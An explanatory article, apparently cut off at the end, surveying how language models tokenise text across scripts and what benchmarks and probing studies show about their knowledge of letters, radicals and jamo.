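# How language models represent letters, initials and word fragments across writing systems

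## Tokens, characters and features

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a single character or a single byte. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *How LLMs read* (2026), an introductory guide from the University of New Mexico. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and passes the model one number for each.

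If a model's vocabulary has an entry for " cheese", with the space in front, the model receives the number of that entry. The number does not indicate that the word begins with c, has six letters or resembles "cheesy". The numbers are arbitrary, so a developer could shuffle all of them before training and get an equally good model. Any information the model has about the letters of " cheese" therefore comes from training.

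Language models do pick up some information about letters, though early tests made it look like very little. In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) gave four models of the time 100 prompts for each of several simple tasks. GPT-4 answered 59% of letter-counting questions correctly, compared with 98% of the matching word-counting questions. Yet all four models scored at least 88% on rearranging a word's letters into a new string, which requires the right letters in the right numbers. Shin and Kaneko suspect that anagrams on the web helped. These models are long out of date, but their successors also have some information about letters they never receive, and it is not obvious where that information is stored or how the models use it.

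### Characters and bytes

Computers store text as bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits (00 to FF). The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called its code point. UTF-8, the encoding that nearly all web pages use, turns each code point into a sequence of one to four bytes.

| Character | Script | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
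| a | Latin | U+0061 | 61 |
| я | Cyrillic | U+044F | D1 8F |
| क | Devanagari (Hindi, Sanskrit) | U+0915 | E0 A4 95 |
| 中 | Han (Chinese) | U+4E2D | E4 B8 AD |
| 한 | Hangul (Korean) | U+D55C | ED 95 9C |

Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, set out the conversion from code point to bytes bit by bit. The letter я, for example, has the code point 44F in hexadecimal, which is 10001001111 in binary. A two-byte sequence has room for eleven bits, with five in the starting byte after the marker 110 and six in the continuation byte after the marker 10. The resulting bytes are 11010001 and 10001111, or D1 8F in hexadecimal. A three-byte character starts with the marker 1110 and has two continuation bytes. All multi-byte scripts share the same 64 continuation bytes, so a continuation byte on its own does not identify a character or even a script.

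UTF-8 uses fewer bytes for characters with lower code points, and basic Latin has the lowest. Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) note in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* that Cyrillic needs two bytes per character, while Tamil, Chinese and Korean need three. Chinese and Korean would not fit into two bytes even if they had lower code points, because two-byte sequences cover only 1,920 code points and the main Unicode blocks hold 20,992 Chinese characters and 11,172 Korean syllables.

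Bytes carry rather little information about spelling. Every Devanagari character begins with E0 A4 or E0 A5, so the first two bytes of क show only which half of the Devanagari block it belongs to. A Korean Hangul syllable combines two or three letters, called jamo, in one square. For example, 한 (*han*) consists of ㅎ (h), ㅏ (a) and ㄴ (n). Unicode assigns a number to each whole syllable, and UTF-8 splits that number into bytes without regard to the letters inside. Korean syllables can begin with any of 19 consonants, but Jang and colleagues count only four possible starting bytes, so the first byte cannot identify the first letter.

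The word "character" is ambiguous. The Tamil word for house, *veedu*, looks like two characters to a Tamil reader but counts as four in Unicode, because the vowel signs have their own code points. Hindi works the same way. From here on, "character" means a Unicode character.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a procedure with a learning phase and a cutting phase. Learning happens once, on a large sample of text. The program starts from single bytes, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary item, and records the join as a merge rule. Then it counts again with the new item in place, and it goes on until the vocabulary reaches the size that the developers chose. Crosley (2026), in *LLM Tokenization*, follows a single word through the process:

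| Merge rule | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | l · o · w · e · r |
| 1. l + o | lo · w · e · r |
| 2. e + r | lo · w · er |
| 3. lo + w | low · er |
| 4. low + er | lower |

The tokeniser cuts new text by applying the rules in the order it learned them. With only these four, "lowest" becomes low · e · s · t, since rules 1 and 3 apply and no rule joins e to s or s to t. A real list has tens of thousands of rules and would probably do better, but frequency still determines every cut. Common words become one token and rare words several, and the cuts match a word's grammar or its script's structure only by chance. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) reports that experiments that trained models on Telugu, Tamil, Devanagari and Gujarati text frequently produced vowel signs with no consonant to attach to, which a screen draws on a dotted circle.

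Before any merging, a splitting rule usually divides the text into word-sized chunks, and merges cannot cross between chunks. The space normally goes with the word that follows it, which is why " cheese" begins with a space. Some newer tokenisers allow merges across words. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) presents tokenisers of this kind, and the one with the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's tokeniser needs 6% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for the same English sentences.

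A tokenizer that starts from bytes can represent any text, because its vocabulary contains all 256 byte values. Firestone and colleagues sort model families into two groups by how they form their other tokens. Qwen, Llama 3, OLMo and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use byte-level vocabularies, in which merges may join any bytes. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback, in which every ordinary token must consist of whole characters and single-byte tokens cover anything the ordinary tokens cannot. For example, Gemma 3 represents ꙮ, a letter that occurs in one fifteenth-century manuscript, with three single-byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE.

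Older byte-level vocabularies can split common characters, not just rare ones, into single-byte tokens. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, point out that GPT-2 needs three tokens (numbers 164, 101 and 222) for 言, an everyday Japanese character meaning "say". More than half of Japanese kanji need three tokens.

Byte-level merging also creates tokens that straddle characters. Firestone and colleagues show how cl100k_base, the GPT-4 tokeniser, cuts the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni"). Nine characters become twelve tokens, of which the first six are:

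E0 A4 | 85 | E0 A4 | 97 | E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | A8

The first two tokens together make अ (*a*), and the next two make ग (*ga*). The fifth contains the complete sign that suppresses the vowel of *ga*, followed by the first two of the three bytes in न (*na*). The sixth token is the last byte of न. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes a way to keep tokens that straddle characters out of the vocabulary in scripts that do not put spaces between words, by making each multi-byte character its own chunk before merging starts. A model can still output bytes in an order that does not form a character. Firestone and colleagues prove that this is possible with any vocabulary that contains incomplete characters, including the single-byte tokens that byte fallback holds in reserve.

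Printed lists of tokens can resemble corrupted text because GPT-2's designers gave every byte a printable stand-in, and later byte-level tokenisers kept the convention. A space appears as Ġ, and the Cyrillic letter р (bytes D1 80) appears as ÑĢ. In a forum post, *Inconsistent, mojibaked tokenization in some but not all Huggingface tokenizers*, a user asked about this kind of output after running Chinese, Japanese and Russian text through a tokeniser.

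### One greeting in five languages

How much this matters depends on the language and the age of the tokeniser. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o*, which announced the model on 13 May 2024, gives token counts for one greeting in twenty languages under GPT-4o's tokeniser and an earlier one. The English version begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o". GPT-4o's tokeniser, o200k_base, has 200,019 items. The earlier one is presumably GPT-4's cl100k_base, which has 100,277. The character counts below include spaces and punctuation.

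| Language | Characters | Tokens, earlier tokeniser | Tokens, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 27 | 24 |
| Russian | 76 | 39 | 23 |
| Hindi | 87 | 90 | 31 |
| Chinese | 34 | 34 | 24 |
| Korean | 55 | 45 | 27 |

The earlier tokeniser split the Hindi sentence, which has 87 characters, into 90 tokens. Those tokens have 89 boundaries between them, but only 86 can fall between characters. At least three must therefore fall inside a character, and probably far more do. GPT-4o's tokeniser averages almost three characters per token on the same sentence.

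The Chinese average of one token per character under the earlier tokeniser does not mean that every character is a single token. For a different sentence, about buying a train ticket, the University of New Mexico guide reports 15 cl100k_base tokens for the Chinese version, as of April 2026. That version has 13 characters, so at least two cuts fell inside a character there too. The larger vocabulary of o200k_base reduces the sentence to 12 tokens, but it still produces partial characters. In *Separate Before You Compress* (2026), o200k_base cuts one Sinhala word into ten pieces, two of which print as placeholder symbols, usually a sign of an incomplete character.

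Other tokenisers vary just as widely. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) compares seven and reports 7.5 tokens per Hindi word for GPT-2, 1.3 per English word for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and 0.67 per Chinese character for Kimi K2, a Chinese open model. An experiment on Hindi spelling with GPT-2 would therefore mostly test how the model handles bytes, and its result would not transfer to a model whose tokens hold whole Hindi words. The script alone does not determine the number of tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) reports that the Gemma tokeniser uses nearly as many tokens for a text in Latin letters as for the same content in Cyrillic, with an average difference of one or two.

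### Kinds of token

"The first letter of a token" means different things for different tokens. Qwen3's tokeniser cuts the Serbian phrase Град градила ("The city was built") into five pieces, which Firestone and colleagues print in full:

Г | рад | ␣г | рад | ила

The marks ␣ and Ġ both stand for a space. The piece Г is a single-character token. Its whole spelling is that one letter, so a model that predicts Г has predicted the word's initial. The piece ␣г is a word-initial fragment one letter long. English text has longer ones, such as Ġver in Ġver · ily, from the forum post about garbled tokens. A word-initial fragment starts with the first letter of the word.

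That does not hold for word-internal fragments such as рад, ила and "ily". The token рад begins with р, but both words it occurs in here begin with г. Researchers testing whether a model represents "the first letter" at such a position have to specify whether they mean the first letter of the token or of the word.

The variants "cheese", " cheese", "Cheese" and " Cheese" are four different byte strings. A vocabulary may hold all four as separate entries with unrelated numbers, and the model has to learn from text that they belong to the same word. Г and ␣г are also a variant pair. Most word-initial tokens in English start with a space byte rather than a letter, so researchers normally strip the space before they assign a token its initial.

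A token that holds only part of a character has no first letter in any ordinary sense. The bytes E0 A4, for example, begin the encodings of 64 Devanagari characters. The next token determines which character it is, but that token may be uninformative by itself. The byte 85, for instance, occurs in the encodings of characters from many scripts.

### Inside the model

A token's number is used only to select a row from a table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers that are adjusted during training. Each vocabulary item has its own row, so " cheese" and "Cheese" start with separate embeddings, which may or may not become similar. A model can spell " cheese" without help from the surrounding text only if the token's embedding encodes the spelling or later computation produces the spelling from that embedding.

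Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state that it receives:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{feed-forward}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here *i* is the position in the text and ℓ is the layer number. Early hidden states tend to stay close to the embedding, and later ones increasingly reflect context and the upcoming prediction.

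Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors at the same position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the value vector from that key's position the head adds to the current hidden state. A head can therefore carry information from "Ġver" to the next position, so that the hidden state at "ily" represents *verily* rather than only its ending. A layer has many heads, each with its own learned weights.

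Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the hidden state. Many recent models multiply two such sums together, but the neuron plays the same role.

After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Predicting "a word that begins with c" therefore means raising the scores of thousands of tokens at once, only a few of which are single letters.

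### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. This direction is a vector *d* such that *h · d*, where *h* is the hidden state, is large when the property holds and small when it does not. "Begins with c" might correspond to one such direction or be spread over several. The model might also have no such feature and only store separate facts about thousands of tokens.

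The cheapest way to look for a feature is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on embeddings or hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe for the initial c computes

$$p(\text{c} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* from tokens with known initials. The test has to use tokens that were absent from the probe's training set. If a probe has no more training examples than the vectors have dimensions, it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones. Success on fresh tokens rules out plain memorising but still leaves room for error. English words in *un-* are mostly negative in meaning, so a probe for the initial u could get many of them right by reading negation.

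A probe also finds only what its designer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it first computes activations *z* and then a reconstruction of the hidden state:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions. There are often tens of thousands of them, and each, with its activation in *z*, is one latent. Training minimises

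$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. With λ at zero, the SAE can reconstruct the hidden state accurately using a dictionary that no one can interpret, while with λ too high, the reconstruction loses detail because too few latents are active. Later versions replace the second term, for instance by allowing only a fixed number of active latents per token.

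That formula has no term for letters or for what the model uses. Researchers attach a meaning to a latent afterwards, by reading the texts on which it is active. A latent that responds to "cheese", "chair" and "cold" is a candidate for a first-letter feature. One that responds almost only to " cheese" and its close variants is a single-token latent. Although every token it responds to begins with c, its activity is not evidence that the model groups words by initial.

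### Presence and use

If a probe can identify the initial c from the hidden state at " cheese" with perfect accuracy, the hidden state contains that information, but later parts of the model may not use it. The letter could be a by-product of something else that training encoded, and the model could spell the word by another route. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter its internals and check whether the output changes.

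Ablation removes something. A researcher can set the output of one attention head to zero, or to its average over many texts, or can delete a single direction from a hidden state by computing

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

for a vector *d* of length 1. If the model then fails to name first letters but still does well on other tasks, the deleted part probably contributed to naming them. A null result is harder to read. Another head may do the same job when the first one drops out, and a direction that a probe found may be only one of several copies.

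Activation patching replaces an internal value instead of deleting it. The researcher asks the model for the first letter of " cheese" and, in a separate run, the first letter of " bread". The researcher then repeats the " bread" run but replaces one internal value, such as the hidden state at the word's position after layer 5, with the corresponding value from the " cheese" run. If the answer changes from b to c, the copied value contained enough information to determine the letter.

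The patch may have carried much more than the initial, since a whole hidden state can contain the word's identity, from which later layers could compute the initial. A narrower patch swaps only the component along the probe's direction and leaves the rest of the hidden state for " bread" unchanged. If the answer still changes to c, the model uses that direction to determine the letter.

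## Tests of what models can do with letters and parts of characters

The simplest way to test what a model can do with letters is to give it a task and check the answer. These behavioural tests don't require access to the model's internals, so researchers can run them on closed models as well as open ones. Most of the scores below come from models of 2024 and 2025. Scores go out of date quickly, so these are now useful mainly for showing which tasks were easy and which were hard.

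### Spelling a word and editing it

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, which are usually single tokens. Each prompt has four worked examples and a question, and ends with an opening quotation mark so that the model has to begin its answer immediately. Most tasks also have a version with words in place of letters, such as deleting a word from a short sentence. If a model can delete words but not letters, its errors with letters evidently don't come from misinterpreting the instruction.

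Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, a sequel to CUTE, list the CUTE scores of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024:

| Task | Example with "cheese" | Letters (% correct) | Words (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell | c h e e s e | 99.8 | – |
| Join spelled-out letters | cheese | 98.4 | – |
| Is there an "r"? | No | 67.1 | 86.8 |
| Delete every "e" | chs | 56.6 | 83.7 |
| Replace "e" with "a" | chaasa | 34.4 | 90.4 |
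| Swap "c" and "s" | sheece | 6.1 | 63.7 |
| Insert "b" after every "e" | chebebseb | 4.2 | 62.0 |

The model spelled nearly every word correctly but got only 4% of the letter insertions right. Its 67% on the yes/no question is also poor, since guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better, but the gap remained. Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, deleted letters correctly 72% of the time, yet it scored 72.8 points lower on inserting letters than on inserting words. Another task asked models to pick which of two words was closer to a third. All but one chose correctly 76 to 93% of the time when the question was about meaning, but only Command R+ and Llama 3 did better than chance when it was about spelling.

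Models generally did better on the letter tasks when the text was split into shorter tokens. Edman and colleagues repeated the tasks with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg", which tokenisers cut into pieces averaging 1.6 characters, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. Scores stayed level or rose on every task except joining spelled-out letters, where models sometimes turned the string into a real word, such as "conquer" for "c q n r w".

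More recent scores follow the same pattern. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives CUTE results for ten models. Five of them, presumably the ones that read bytes instead of tokens, insert letters correctly at least 99% of the time. The other five do so 17 to 32% of the time. These five swap letters correctly in 3 to 18% of real words, but in 52 to 90% of random strings. So they can swap letters, and they fail mostly when the letters are hidden inside a familiar word.

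### Languages with shorter tokens

English is an extreme case because its tokens are long. EXECUTE covers eight languages and gives instructions in English and examples in the language being tested. A Hindi consonant and its vowel sign count as one character here, although Unicode counts them separately. The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and the token lengths are averages over the tokenisers of five model families.

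| Language | Characters per token | Spell (%) | Insert a character (%) | Insert a word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | 99.5 | 13.5 | 96.6 |
| Russian | 2.14 | 96.7 | 12.0 | 93.1 |
| Arabic | 1.90 | 81.0 | 17.8 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 1.31 | 71.3 | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| Korean | 1.25 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 94.1 |
| Japanese | 1.22 | 92.2 | 77.6 | 47.2 |
| Chinese | 1.20 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 47.5 |
| Amharic | 0.48 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 92.8 |

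Character insertion almost always gets easier as tokens get shorter. Models usually insert words more accurately than characters, but in Chinese and Japanese the reverse is true, probably because a single character is often one token while a word may be several, with no spaces to mark where it ends. The Hindi scores are due more to Llama than to Hindi, since Qwen 2.5 32B, a smaller model, got 89.0% of Hindi character insertions and 95.5% of word insertions right.

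The Amharic result is surprising because Amharic has the least training text of the eight languages. Edman and colleagues suspected that this helped, because a model with little training in a language has little tendency to drift towards its real words. Another possible explanation is that Amharic characters take about two tokens each, so the model processes every character separately. To test the two explanations separately, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 English in two altered forms. One replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character, which hid the words and made the tokens short. The other kept the Latin letters but fed them in one byte at a time.

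Letter insertion rose from 13.5% to 98.6% with the Amharic cipher, but only to 20.9% with single bytes. The byte version is a weak control for whether familiar words get in the way, because it also badly hurt performance on the word tasks, with word insertion falling from 96.6% to 1.4%. The model had rarely seen English in that form, and it produced random capitals, extra spaces and endless repetitions. The cipher result shows that Llama 3.3 can insert characters almost perfectly, but it is unclear how much of its failure in ordinary English comes from hidden letters and how much from interference by familiar words.

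### Radicals, kanji and jamo

Most Chinese characters consist of smaller components. In 花 (*huā*, "flower"), the top part 艹 means "herb" and the bottom part 化 (*huà*) suggests the pronunciation. Dictionaries use the word "radical" for the component under which they list a character, but language model researchers often use it for any large component. No token or byte corresponds to a radical inside a character, so a model can learn about radicals only from text that discusses them or from indirect clues.

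Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024), in *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, collected 14,648 characters with their radicals and strokes. They had models name each character's radicals from top to bottom and left to right. Claude 3, working from text alone, named the first radical correctly for 70.0% of characters, the second for 5.6% and the third for 0.4%. GPT-4 scored 57.9%, 6.3% and 0.2%.

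As Wu and colleagues suggest, the first radical often relates to the character's meaning, so a model might infer 艹 from "flower" without any information about what 花 looks like. The other results fit this explanation. When GPT-4 had to choose a character's layout from eight options, such as top-bottom or left-right, it did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common layout. It named the first stroke correctly for 27% of characters, compared with 32% for always naming the most common stroke. It did better than the baseline at counting strokes, with an average error of 2.0 compared with 3.1.

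EXECUTE sets a harder task, in which the model has to give a character's whole decomposition. The expected answer for 晚 ("evening") is ⿰日免, where ⿰ means that 日 ("sun") stands to the left of 免 ("avoid"). Qwen 2.5 32B scored 16.4%, and none of the other ten models reached 4%. Models did far better when they only had to say whether a character contains a given radical. Gemma 2 9B scored highest on that task, at 81.1%.

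Japanese kanji come from traditional Chinese characters and can be broken into parts in the same way. For example, 樟 ("camphor tree") consists of 木 ("tree") and 章 ("chapter"). The best model decomposed 9.2% of kanji correctly, and the best score on the yes/no task was 86.4%. Edman and colleagues think 木 is probably easier to find in 樟 than 章, because only 木 fits the meaning. They also had models rewrite kanji in hiragana, the Japanese syllable script, such as 元気 as げんき (*genki*). The models had partial success at this task, which requires knowing how a word sounds. A word's shape does not determine its sound.

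Korean is more regular, since each jamo (letter) stands for a sound. The syllable 둘 (*dul*, "two"), for example, consists of ㄷ (d), ㅜ (u) and ㄹ (l). The best model wrote out 66.4% of syllables correctly as jamo, and Gemma 2 27B was 96.6% accurate at judging whether a syllable contains a given jamo. These scores are much higher than those for radicals but well below the 99% the same models reach when spelling English words.

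Shin and Kaneko had compared English, Chinese, Korean and Japanese a year earlier. GPT-4 counted characters correctly in 70% of the Chinese prompts, 59% of the English, 55% of the Japanese and 49% of the Korean. When it had to count jamo instead of syllables, its Korean score fell to 27%. In one prompt, GPT-4 had to list every syllable containing ㄴ (n) in 안녕하세요 반갑습니다 ("Hello, nice to meet you"). The right answer is 안, 녕, 반 and 니, but it gave 안, 반, 갑 and 습.

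In that comparison, Korean was harder than English for all three models on nearly every task, whereas in EXECUTE, Korean was much easier to edit. The two studies used different models, and Shin and Kaneko tested phrases and whole sentences rather than single words. Their sample prompts are also in Korean, so some of the errors may come from misread instructions.

### Practical tasks and step-by-step reasoning

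Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) based the ten tasks in *SUBTOKENTEST* on ordinary uses, because few people need a chatbot to swap two letters in a word. The tasks have 1,700 test items in all. The study compared models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, with reasoning models that write out intermediate steps first, such as DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o4-mini has low and high reasoning settings. Scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

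| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Mask digits in phone, card and ID numbers | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Read diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 | 94 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 | 91 |
| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |

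Reasoning helps because the model can write a token out as separate characters, each its own token. The task then resembles the ones with random strings in CUTE. Hou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 does this in its reasoning. But reasoning takes many more tokens, an average of 2,102 for R1 on the keystroke tasks compared with 21 for V3.

Despite the low cipher scores, GPT-5's answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, so it was usually wrong by only a few characters. The models were weak at drawing tables with aligned columns. GPT-5 aligned the columns correctly in 36% of cases, and o4-mini with the high budget, the best of the large models, did so in 59%.

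Small models gained much less from reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs did worse than the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B on most tasks. When Hou and colleagues forced it to reason for a set number of tokens about DNA, RNA and protein sequences, its answers improved as that number rose to roughly 2,000, then got worse. Since this model had almost no success with such sequences to begin with, stronger models may not show the same decline.

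### Scores from 2026

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) has the newest scores, for eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The easiest tasks are close to solved for models of this size. Several almost always identified correctly whether a string contains a given letter. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 69.8% of strings at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Most of the larger models also scored at least 90% at recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings.

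Two tasks remained hard. One was computing edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, got 89% right, and no other model got more than 43%. The other was copying out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. gpt-oss-20b also had the best score on this task, 6.75%.

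A reasoning mode made little difference on tasks that were already nearly solved. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without it, but Qwen3.6 27B dropped from 95.2% to 88.6% on palindromes with it.

Larni and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to tokenisation, because random strings, which have shorter tokens, were often easier than English words. Their evidence on string length is mixed, however. Without reasoning, models gave the right length for 97.7% of single-token English words but 46.2% of words with six or more tokens, even though a single token hides all of a word's letters. Words with six or more tokens are also long, and the model has to add up more pieces, so length may explain much of the drop.

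*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models on a different task, counting one particular letter in a word, as in the well-known question about the r's in "strawberry". The older models it tested, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, scored close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. These results are little evidence of how the large models of late 2026 perform, and SyntaxBench doesn't provide that evidence either, because it includes no closed models.

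None of these benchmarks gives separate scores for models that can run code. Running code should remove most of the difficulty, because a program receives the string as characters. In Python, for example, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. The model only has to copy the word into the program, which requires no information about its letters.

### Interpreting right and wrong answers

A model may answer correctly because it has memorised the spelling of a common word or inferred a radical from a character's meaning. Questions about a word's first letter are especially easy. Edman and colleagues avoided them in CUTE because alliteration and acronyms give a model more opportunities to learn first letters than other letters. When a reasoning model writes out "c h e e s e" before deleting the e's, its success shows that it can spell the word and edit visible letters. It may use the letter information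 in the hidden state at " cheese" only to spell the word.

A wrong answer does not always show that a model lacks knowledge of letters. In Shin and Kaneko's tests, GPT-4 often failed to insert a letter at a stated position. It also had trouble inserting whole words at stated positions, though it replaced words almost perfectly, so some of its letter errors came from difficulty with positions. Scoring rules can also cause an answer to be marked wrong. CUTE counts "H-E-L-L-O" as a misspelling because it expects lowercase letters separated by spaces. In EXECUTE, Qwen 2.5 32B spelled only 57.7% of Hindi words correctly, although it correctly inserted characters into 89.0% of them. It may have separated vowel signs from their consonants, which the benchmark would count as a mistake.

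Hou and colleagues also examined the hidden states of a model that failed their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It got 2% of items right when converting text into a log of keystrokes and 0% when converting a log into text. They trained linear probes to predict how often each character occurs in a string from the hidden state at the string's last token. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on shuffled labels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false predictions, averaged over characters and counts.

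The real probes scored far higher than the baseline, which scored about 0.16. Their scores were still low at the embedding stage but rose steeply within the first two or three layers, as attention brought in information from the earlier tokens. So the model had a good deal of information about the characters at that position, even though it failed the keystroke tasks.

The probes worked best on ordinary words and strings of symbols, less well on misspelled words and worst on random letters. This is almost the reverse of CUTE, where random strings were easier. The two results are compatible because the probe reads only the last position, while a model editing a random string can use attention to look up each short token at its own position.

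## Probes that read letters from embeddings and layers

A token's embedding, like its spelling, is the same in every context, so it is a natural first place to look for information about letters. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) used a probe that spells out whole tokens from their embeddings.

The probe, SpellingBee, is a small language model whose output is letters. It receives one embedding *e* and predicts the letters $w_1, w_2, \dots$ in order, each from the embedding and the letters before it:

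$$P(w \mid e) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid e, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Itzhak and Levy trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. But " dogs" is an easy test item if " dog" is in the training set, because their embeddings are close together. So they repeated the test after removing the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token from the training set, and again after also removing every token that shares a lemma (dictionary form) with a test token. The scores are the percentages of test tokens for which the probe got every letter right.

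| Embeddings | Full training set | Neighbours removed | Shared lemmas also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (English) | 31.8 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium (English) | 32.9 | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9 | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| Random vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The probe could spell up to a third of the English tokens, but nearly half of that success depended on closely related tokens in the training set. Without them, it could still spell about one token in six. AraBERT's higher score may come from the rich word structure of Arabic or just from shorter tokens.

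A low score does not show that the letters are missing. Itzhak and Levy also tested CharacterBERT, a model that computes each word's embedding from its letters. With related words removed, SpellingBee spelled only 12.9% of its words, compared with 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base. A new probe spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens from embeddings that Itzhak and Levy had trained specifically for spelling, so the probe can score much higher. They then trained a RoBERTa-Large model starting from those embeddings. From step 1,000 onward, its validation loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss of a model started from random embeddings, so the extra spelling information did little for word prediction.

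### One letter at a time

In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet. Each probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can combine the numbers in an embedding non-linearly.

Few tokens contain a z, so a probe could score well by always predicting no. Kaushal and Mahowald therefore balanced each letter's data, using equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter. They used about 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing, and kept all tokens with the same lemma in the same set. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on random embeddings and got F1 scores of around 50.

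GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored highest, with an F1 of 93.7. RoBERTa scored 86.4, GPT-2 84.3 and the two versions of BERT about 78. GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other, reached at most 67.6. Kaushal and Mahowald also tested whether a probe could detect from two GPT-J embeddings that one token is part of another, as "ome" is part of "some". The probe scored 86.6, but random embeddings gave 70.0 because some short tokens, such as "en", occur inside many others.

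Rare letters were easiest to detect. Probes on GPT-J scored above 93 for J, W, X, Q and Z, and between 83 and 86 for U, A, O and E. Letters were easier to detect in short tokens than in long ones. They were no easier to detect in frequent tokens, which is evidence against the idea that the model only learns the spelling of very common words.

A letter's position in the token made little difference. The probes detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and they stayed above chance for letters ten or more places into a token. These percentages are recall, the share of letters present that the probes detect, so they don't reflect false alarms.

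For other scripts, Kaushal and Mahowald used multilingual BART, a model with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. They included every letter that occurs in at least 250 tokens of its script.

| Script | F1 | Standard deviation | F1, random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | 81.4 | 3.8 | 45.7 |
| Latin (English letters) | 81.0 | 3.3 | 39.1 |
| Devanagari | 78.6 | 6.6 | 50.8 |
| Arabic | 76.4 | 10.5 | 51.9 |

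The scores are well above the controls in all four scripts, so letter information in embeddings is not limited to the Latin alphabet. The ranking of the scripts means little, because the five-point gap between Cyrillic and Arabic is only half of Arabic's standard deviation. Kaushal and Mahowald could not separate lemmas across so many languages, so related forms could occur in both training and test data, which made the test easier than the English one in that respect. The Arabic-script tokens may include Persian and Malay as well as Arabic.

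### Token length and the 93.7

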